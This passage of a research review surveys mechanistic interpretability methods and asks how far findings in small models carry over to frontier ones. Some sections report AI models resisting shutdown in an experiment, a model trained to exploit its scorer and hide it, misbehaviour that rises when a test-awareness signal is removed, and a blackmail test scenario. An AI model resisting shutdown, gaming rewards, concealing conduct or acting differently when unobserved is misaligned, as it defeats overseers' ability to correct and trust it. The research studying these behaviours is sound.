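The claim that language models *do* this has **failed** at level 3 in its strong form, which equates prompting with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. The weaker claim, that some layers improve a small inner model by gradient steps, is **untested** at level 3. The experiments on LLaMA models compared outputs but didn't test for such steps in the models' internal features. They also didn't include numerical regression problems, which would have helped to separate the network's effect from the task's. Both claims are **untested** at level 4, since none of these studies examined a production model.

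To reverse the conclusion about the strong claim that in-context learning is gradient descent, researchers would need a fine-tuning method that reproduces both a prompted model's answers and how those answers change with the order of the examples. The method would also need to match the prompted model much more closely in trained networks than in untrained ones.

Activation patching could test the weaker claim. In a gradient step, each example contributes in proportion to its remaining error and its similarity to the test input. Researchers could look for attention heads that follow this rule in a pretrained model, patch in a different error, and check whether the answer changes by the predicted amount. If a method that reliably finds gradient steps in regression networks found none in language models, the weaker claim would fail too.

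## Complete reverse-engineering: from small networks to Claude and Gemini

Much of the research on particular mechanisms served the larger goal of explaining whole networks. As testingthewaters recalls, Elhage and colleagues compared this in 2021 to turning a compiled program back into human-readable source code. Researchers have come close to fully explaining a few toy models but not any frontier model, and two of the laboratories that led the attempt now prioritize other work.

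### What "in full" meant

The modular addition network is the usual example of a fully explained network. Nanda and colleagues could check their explanation on every possible input, and it left little of importance unexplained except exactly how the neurons multiply.

Nobody can list every input to a frontier model, so a full explanation would have to predict what the model does on text the researchers haven't tried. It would also have to cover most of the computation, not just the parts that make sense. A partial explanation only has to identify some of the parts responsible for one behaviour and show by intervention that the behaviour depends on them.

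### Attribution graphs

The most detailed published attempt to trace computation in a production model uses attribution graphs, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that the state is Texas, or it might have stored a direct association between the two cities. The method has five steps:

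1. Train a more readable replacement for the MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a great many features (30 million for Haiku), of which only a few are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one.
2. Run the original model on the prompt and copy its attention weights and normalisation factors into the replacement as fixed numbers. Add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original, so that the two models give exactly the same output on this prompt.
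3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest outputs, and calculate how much each node adds to each later one.
4. Prune the graph, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the answer, whether direct or through other nodes. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes at the cost of about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
5. Group similar features by hand, form a hypothesis, and test it by changing those features in the original model.

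The calculation in step 3 is simple because, with attention fixed, everything between two features is linear. If feature s has activation a_s, and w_st is the combined strength of all the paths from s to t, then

```
influence of s on t = a_s · w_st
```

These influences plus a constant add up to the total input of t. For example, if a "Texas" feature had an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5, it would add 2 to the input of a feature that promotes "Austin".

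The real graph contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affects the answer, though the model doesn't rely on it alone.

Lindsey and colleagues found that the graphs gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They think the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms even in those cases. A person needs hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words.

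Reconstruction error accounts for some of the shortfall. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised error of about 22 per cent. In an 18-layer test model, a replacement model without error terms predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match but doesn't explain the missing computation.

Attention is the more serious omission. Because the researchers copy the attention weights from the original model, a graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. When a model repeats "Aunt Sally", where the head attends is most of the mechanism. Kamath and colleagues later tried to fill this gap using that example.

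### Models trained to be readable

OpenAI tried changing the model instead of the method. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The researchers then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could still do a given task.

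One task was to end a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit needed two MLP neurons and one attention head. The first neuron detected quotation marks of either kind, and the second distinguished double from single. The head used the first neuron to find the opening mark and copied the mark's type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss.

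Another circuit estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted that a long text would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did. This is good evidence for their explanation, because they hadn't used those mistakes to find the circuit.

But each of these explanations covers a single task rather than a whole model. The sparse models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and the team had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

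To help explain ordinary models, Gao's team trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing ordinary model at each layer. When they edited a feature in the sparse model and translated the edit, the ordinary model's predictions changed in the expected direction. The result is preliminary and the models were small. An explanation of the sparse model applies to the ordinary one only to the extent that the bridges translate accurately.

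### Two laboratories change course

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. In December 2025 his team explained why it had given up on complete reverse-engineering in favour of what it calls pragmatic interpretability.

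Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several obstacles to complete reverse-engineering. Learned dictionaries of features leave a large error that does not appear to be going away, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Current models also write long chains of reasoning, sample their words at random and call outside tools. A single decision can therefore depend on thousands of passes through the network, whereas an attribution graph explains only one pass. The paper also reports no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough to use at the frontier.

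The team now starts from a task with a measurable result and tries the simplest method first. When some models resisted being shut down in an experiment, the team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning rather than examining its activations, which would have taken a lot of resources. They concluded that the model was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

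The team also holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because it is too easy to spend months studying quirks that won't generalise. It still sees ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, which should be judged by what it achieves on real tasks.

Anthropic moved in the same direction a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full understanding had proved difficult, and partial answers had become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so its written output is a less reliable guide to how it reached an answer. Investigators also wanted to know why Claude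 models had misbehaved in real incidents.

DeepMind's obstacles are evidence about whether full explanation is feasible, whereas Anthropic's urgency would be a reason to do something else first even if full explanation were certain to work in twenty years.

Some researchers still defend the older goal. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that important scientific advances usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who study a model's internals take on extra work and then have to compete with people who use only its text, so the research that survives is whatever wins that competition, whether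 or not it adds to understanding.

Neither argument shows that a full explanation is possible. Cammarata's claim that most neurons already have a readable role is more direct evidence. He proposes that researchers go back to studying neurons and circuits directly, using AI agents to run many experiments. The idea has attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with his employer, Goodfire. If he is right, DeepMind has much less reason to worry about superposition, but its concern about long chains of reasoning remains.

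### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's researchers now often begin with a tool that describes activations in words rather than looking for circuits. To build it, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models together. One, the verbaliser, takes a single activation vector and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the vector from that description alone.

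Both begin as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that h comes from. Neither can do its job at first, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write summaries of many text snippets. They trained the verbaliser to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. After that they trained the pair on a single measure:

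```
loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²
share of variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)
```

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor rebuild it most accurately. The share of variance explained rose from 0.3–0.4 after training on the summaries to 0.6–0.8.

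This measure doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In early runs without the summaries, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while their scores kept improving. The finished ones don't seem to use a private code, since paraphrasing a description or translating it into French reduces accuracy only slightly. But the summaries introduce a bias. The instructions asked Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model must be "thinking" at the end of each snippet, so it isn't surprising that the descriptions read like thoughts.

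The descriptions were most useful as a source of hypotheses during Anthropic's pre-release study of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one transcript, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, and before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. A tool that only repeated the prompt's text probably would not have led them to this hypothesis.

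In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The text descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand, so the researchers tested this with an older method, an attribution graph. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the calculator ran, and it outweighed the feature for 92 from the calculator's result.

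Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Replacing the original activation with a rebuilt one did not change the rhyme.

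### Errors in the descriptions

The verbaliser often makes things up. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Its claims about a passage's theme were right more often than its claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training.

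Researchers can count these errors by checking against the passage. They can't check statements about what the model was planning or suspected in the same way, so the error rate for the most interesting claims is unknown. The verbaliser is also a full language model, so it could infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

In one experiment, AI agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Agents equipped with a natural language autoencoder identified the cause of the behaviour without seeing the training data, while adding a sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help. But the autoencoder's verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, which had learned from documents describing those flaws, so it may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activations.

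Each description also takes about 500 tokens, so it is impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Even a perfect description would give the contents of one activation but not the steps that produced it, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say the method can't reveal the algorithms a model implements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the method fails because nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and because the description may be wrong.

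### Awareness of being tested

Researchers have used these tools to test whether a model can tell a test from real use when it doesn't mention the difference. Heidari and colleagues had found such a signal in open models with linear probes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on Anthropic's existing tests. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent, Google DeepMind reports. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nanda (2025) cites this in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* as a case where a simple method beat complex ones.

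The 8 per cent is an imperfect measure of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Subtracting a direction can have side effects, and subtracting several other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same signal in Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail the engineer. In one run, the model declined to do so. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

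To see whether this was an isolated case, they described 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5 per cent of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing.

Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations tested. Adding or subtracting a "being tested" direction also moved the rate as expected, but this is weaker evidence because the verbaliser reads the same activations that the researchers altered. The rates are useful only for comparison. On the blackmail test, the method flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from the model's own words.

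### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026, is a simpler way to turn activations into words. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one matrix for each layer. Multiplying an activation by that matrix estimates which tokens the activation makes the model more likely to produce later, so a researcher can read a concept in the middle layers before it appears in the answer.

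The average is noisy because some positions give very unrepresentative matrices. In October, Anthropic published an improved version called the J++ lens. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix to each cluster, and combines the matrices using learned weights. The weights mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens was better than the original at revealing intermediate results in a model's reasoning. The Texas step in the Dallas question would be an example of such a result.

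The lens is a single linear map at each layer, so it can't make up an explanation as a verbaliser can, but it returns only a list of tokens. It may also miss most of the model's processing. The paper that introduced it, as summarised in RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing.

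### What these tools owe to toy models

Attribution graphs draw the most on toy-model research. Like Elhage and colleagues' 2021 analysis of small transformers, they separate where an attention head attends from what information it moves, then hold the attention patterns fixed and trace the remaining paths. Their features come from the sparse dictionaries inspired by the toy model of superposition. The graphs also explain the MLP layers, which the 2021 analysis left out, but they don't explain why a head attends where it does.

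The newer tools rely much less on findings from toy models. The Jacobian lens relies on the residual stream and on the idea that directions carry meaning, but it doesn't assume any mechanism found in a toy model. A natural language autoencoder relies on a large language model's ability to describe its own activations, which a network trained on modular addition doesn't have, and it doesn't assume that features are directions. Researchers still check their readings by intervention, as they did with toy models, and in the Russian and calculator cases those checks provide evidence beyond the plausibility of the explanation.

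### Verdicts

Full explanation has **failed** at levels 3 and 4 with the methods tried so far. The best attempt on a production model produced explanations that its researchers found satisfactory for about a quarter of prompts, left a sizeable reconstruction error and took the attention weights as given. Other methods, such as Cammarata's neuron-by-neuron approach or a bridge from a sparse model, are **untested** at level 4.

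Partial explanation has **held in part** at levels 3 and 4. Researchers can trace some of Claude's behaviours to internal features and alter the behaviour by changing those features, as they did with Texas and California. They can't yet do this for most prompts. Natural language autoencoders don't solve this problem, because they describe what a model represents without explaining how it computes.

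## Which differences between small and large models change the mechanism

Besides size, frontier models differ from toy models in ways that include architecture, random starting weights and further training as an assistant. A few studies come close to testing these differences one at a time.

### Architecture

In an ordinary attention layer, every head has its own queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its own values, which are the information it moves. Grouped query attention saves memory by having several heads share keys and values while keeping separate queries. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 query heads in each layer but only four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

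*Architecture, Not Scale* compares Pythia, which has ordinary attention, with Qwen2.5 on the name task, on repeated random tokens and on simple facts that every model in the family knew, such as the capital of France. The table shows how many heads had to be ablated, starting with the most important, to destroy 80 per cent of each model's performance.

| Model | Name task | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
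| Pythia-160M | 5 | No measurable induction | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the paper gives one ablation in a table and eight in the text. It concludes that architecture is a better predictor than size of how concentrated a circuit is. If so, most deployed frontier models might be easier to interpret than people expect, because they use grouped query attention or something similar.

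However, the two columns of counts aren't directly comparable. One ablation in Qwen disables a set of values shared by six or seven query heads, and so disables those heads too. Six ablations in Qwen2.5-7B can therefore disable up to 42 heads, more than the 28 in Pythia-6.9B. After this correction, Qwen no longer has an advantage on the name task but still has a large one on facts.

The paper acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe. The Qwen models received the facts as questions, while the Pythia models received them as sentences to complete. The choice of facts also affected the number of ablations needed, which fell from 93 to four when the test used all the facts that Pythia-6.9B itself could recall.

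In the two larger Qwen models, the critical heads for both names and facts are in the first layer. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted whole layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that losing the first layer ruined predictions in general, while losing a middle layer usually did little harm. Damage from ablating these heads may therefore show only that the model needs its first layer for predictions in general.

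Qwen's first layer also seems unusually sensitive to rounding, for reasons unrelated to sharing keys and values. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) reports that the fixed offsets Qwen models add to their keys reach 402 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. In *Fast 4-bit KV-Cache Decoding on Hopper GPUs Without FP4 Hardware* (2026), rounding the stored keys and values to eight bits raised Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.31 to 78.2. With the first layer left unrounded, perplexity was 6.59. A model based on Llama 3.1, which has grouped query attention but no such offsets, performed almost as well after the same rounding as before it.

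Testing general ability after an ablation would help to distinguish a circuit from general damage. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut its performance on mathematical word problems by about 41 per cent, but on general tasks by only 1 per cent. *Architecture, Not Scale* found that ablating random heads in middle layers did no harm, but it reports no check of general language ability after the first-layer ablations. Kapl and colleagues compared ordinary, grown and looped models, all trained on the same tokens, and their comparison is better evidence that architecture changes how much a model relies on particular heads.

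### Random starting weights

Trott found that previous-token heads form in different layers depending on the seed. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured such differences exactly for the name task in GPT-2 small and five models of the same design that differ from one another only in their seed.

They took pairs of prompts that differ only in which name is repeated. At the last token of one prompt, they replaced the outputs of a set of heads with the same heads' outputs on the other prompt. The replacement succeeded if the model switched to the other answer. They defined circuit size as the number of heads in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 per cent of the time. This gives much smaller circuits than the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues, because the rest of the network keeps running normally.

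All six models gave the right name at least 98.9 per cent of the time. Switching the answer took three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of the other five models. In each of those five, only one of the 10,296 possible pairs was enough. With the threshold at 95 per cent, some of the five needed three heads. One of them went from two heads to three and back during the second half of training, while its accuracy hardly changed.

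These counts exaggerate the differences somewhat. With a cutoff of 95 per cent, a model whose best pair of heads succeeds 95.1 per cent of the time has a two-head circuit, and a model whose best pair succeeds 94.9 per cent of the time has a larger one, although the two models are nearly the same. The models may also share an algorithm that different heads carry out, as Schiffman's work on algorithmic cores suggests. But a researcher who finds two heads in a small model and three in a large one shouldn't attribute the difference to size.

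He et al. found that recalling a country's capital takes exactly three heads in the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, but two in the model with 1.5 billion. No single head was enough in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet *Architecture, Not Scale* reports that one ablation destroys recall there. He et al. swapped activity at the last token, whereas the ablation removed it everywhere. Still, both results are what we would expect if the first layer is necessary for recall but doesn't carry the answer by itself.

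### How many experiments a claim needs

A finding about a circuit also depends on which prompts the researchers happened to test. Suppose a set of heads switches the answer at a true rate μ, and the researchers want to establish that μ is above a threshold τ, with a chance of at most α of asserting this if it is false. He and colleagues show that the average number of interventions must be at least

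```
N = ln(1/α) / D
D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))
```

With τ at 0.90 and α at 0.05, the minimum is about 290 interventions if the true rate is 0.94, 1,260 if it is 0.92, and 5,230 if it is 0.91. Halving the distance between the true rate and the threshold roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. In the experiments, the actual number was 3.5 to 19 times the minimum.

Showing that three heads are enough requires finding only one set that works. Showing that no two are enough takes much more computation because it requires ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Ordinary practice is less careful. When the researchers simply estimated success rates from 100 prompts, they accepted 38 per cent of claims that were false by half a percentage point.

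They then tried the method on seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They registered 223 claims about circuits in advance, predicted the resources needed to test each one, and confirmed 220. The resources used fell within the predicted range 89 per cent of the time. Each result applies to one model and one kind of prompt, so the results strengthen the evidence for the original finding but don't show that it transfers.

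Some claims cannot be established from behaviour alone. He and colleagues constructed two small networks with different internal structures but exactly the same output probabilities in the tested setting. D is therefore zero for any test that uses only inputs and outputs, and no number of trials can distinguish the networks.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Researchers without access to a closed model often study an open one and hope that their results apply to both. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, tested part of this assumption on eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Their main task was a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question they calculated

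```
ℓ = log P(yes) − log P(no)
```

which requires only the probabilities that some providers reveal. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded the change in ℓ, which measures how much the answer depends on that sentence.

The median agreement over all pairs of models, measured by r² (where 1 is perfect), was 0.718 for ℓ but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences and 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. Two models can both answer "yes" while relying on different parts of the passage.

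Part of this gap comes from the statistics. Any two competent models give high values of ℓ when the right answer is yes and low values when it is no, which produces a strong correlation even if their confidence varies quite differently within each group. When Chlenski and colleagues looked at the groups separately, the gap nearly vanished:

| Questions | Agreement on ℓ | Agreement on which sentences matter |
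|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Right answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Right answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |

The overall figure for ℓ therefore overstates how alike the models are. But the disagreement about sentences is real, because measurement noise would still have allowed an agreement of at least 0.91.

Another likely reason is that a passage often contains several clues, and training rewards a right answer whichever clue the model uses. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o usually had the same most influential sentence when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer. In the third of cases where this support was strongest, the two models agreed 82 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in the rest. Choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question would have matched GPT-4o in 63 per cent of the cases with the strongest support.

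The open models' average attention patterns agreed closely, with a median of 0.904, but one model's attention explained only about 0.2 per cent of the variation in which sentences mattered to another. Deleting a sentence changed the models' final activations by similar amounts, but the changes along the direction that separates "yes" from "no" were much less similar.

If an open model and a closed model disagree in these tests, that is a good reason not to infer the closed model's mechanisms from the open one. Agreement is weaker evidence that the mechanisms match, because different circuits can respond to the same sentence. The method also doesn't work on the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose providers don't reveal token probabilities.

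### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Many findings about circuits come from base models, which have only learned to predict text. Developers turn a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. If this later training replaced the circuits, few of these findings would apply to the assistants people use.

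Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base models went along with it 65 to 87 per cent of the time, and the tuned models 22 to 37 per cent. The most important attention heads were still largely the same, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, where two lists of ten heads with eight in common would have an overlap of 0.67. The connections between parts of the model overlapped less, at 0.39 to 0.61. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) also found that fine-tuning changes the connections more than the parts.

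Researchers can expect to find the same heads in base models and their tuned versions, but not effects of the same size. Suppressing them had smaller effects in the tuned models, partly because those models seldom treated the false statement as true even without suppression. Pandere and colleagues therefore go too far in expecting tools built on base models to transfer directly to the tuned versions.

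The best causal evidence concerns models that abandon a right answer when the user hints at a wrong one, for example by writing "I think the answer is B." *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) tracked this behaviour across the training stages of two open model families. Replacing a tuned model's query and output weights in the responsible attention heads with the base model's barely changed its behaviour, so later training had not built the tendency into those weights. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing hints, was enough to make it follow hints in a chat.

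Reinforcement learning then strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out how, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions before and after this stage. The swap moved each version 61 to 73 per cent of the way towards the other's behaviour. The first set of control layers failed a rule set in advance, but a second set, chosen to avoid the layers involved, had little effect. The result is limited to multiple-choice questions, since the same heads played only a modest role when models wrote free-form answers. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026) likewise found that training a model to rely on evidence in its prompt mostly strengthened heads that already did this.

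The kind of training may also matter. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained the same base models on the same data with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Both methods kept most of the base model's features, but supervised fine-tuning added more specialised ones.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar contrast for circuits, in which reinforcement learning preserved about 68 per cent of the original circuit's heads and supervised fine-tuning preserved 52 per cent. But each circuit contained roughly half of the model's heads, so random sets of the same sizes would have preserved about 51 and 46 per cent. The reinforcement learning also started from the fine-tuned model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two methods.

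More intensive or narrower training can change circuits considerably. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on particular tasks and found that the attention parts of the circuits shifted substantially, even for tasks the models already did well, while the MLP parts were more stable.

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) found that training models to reason at length made many new attention heads active. In models trained on another model's reasoning, about two thirds of the originally active heads remained active. The new heads' contribution is unclear. Disabling some of them lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a 30-problem mathematics exam from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem, but raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent.

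A base model's circuit is therefore a reasonable first guess for the circuit in its instruction-tuned version, but a less reliable one after long reasoning training. None of these studies compared a production model with its own base model.

### A study that varies one factor at a time

The name task would suit a bridging study, because researchers know its algorithm well in small models and haven't tested it in a production model. The study could begin with toy transformers trained only on sentences from the task, then change one thing at each step:

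| Step | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random starting weights, in ten toy models | Design, size, training data and prompts |
| 2 | Training data, from task sentences to ordinary text | Design, size and prompts |
| 3 | Attention, from ordinary to grouped query | Parameter count, training data and prompts |
| 4 | Size, from 0.1 to 10 billion parameters | Type of attention, training data and prompts |
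| 5 | Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | The base model and prompts |
| 6 | Prompts, from templates to natural text | The models |
| 7 | The model, to a production model and its base version | Prompts, tests and criteria |

Before starting, the researchers would fix their tests and criteria for success. At every step they would measure how often swapping the proposed heads switches the answer, and how much removing them harms the name task and the prediction of ordinary text. The ordinary-text measurement would catch a case like Qwen's first layer. They would also train several seeds at each of the smaller sizes, and attribute a difference to size or architecture only if it clearly exceeded the differences between seeds.

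The third step is feasible. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) trained models with each kind of attention, matched at 500 million parameters, on the same 15 billion tokens. It compared the models' performance, but a pair like this could also be used to compare circuits.

Changing one factor at a time can't show whether its effect depends on the other factors, as Falk and Heckman's framework makes clear. For example, grouped query attention might concentrate a circuit in a large model but not in a small one. Researchers should therefore train at least four models, covering two sizes, each with and without grouped query attention.

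Only the developer can carry out the last step, but outside researchers could supply the prompts, tests and criteria, and estimate how many interventions the developer would need to run. If the mechanism was present in the first six steps but not the last, the cause would probably be something the open models lacked, such as much heavier reinforcement learning, and the researchers could vary that next.
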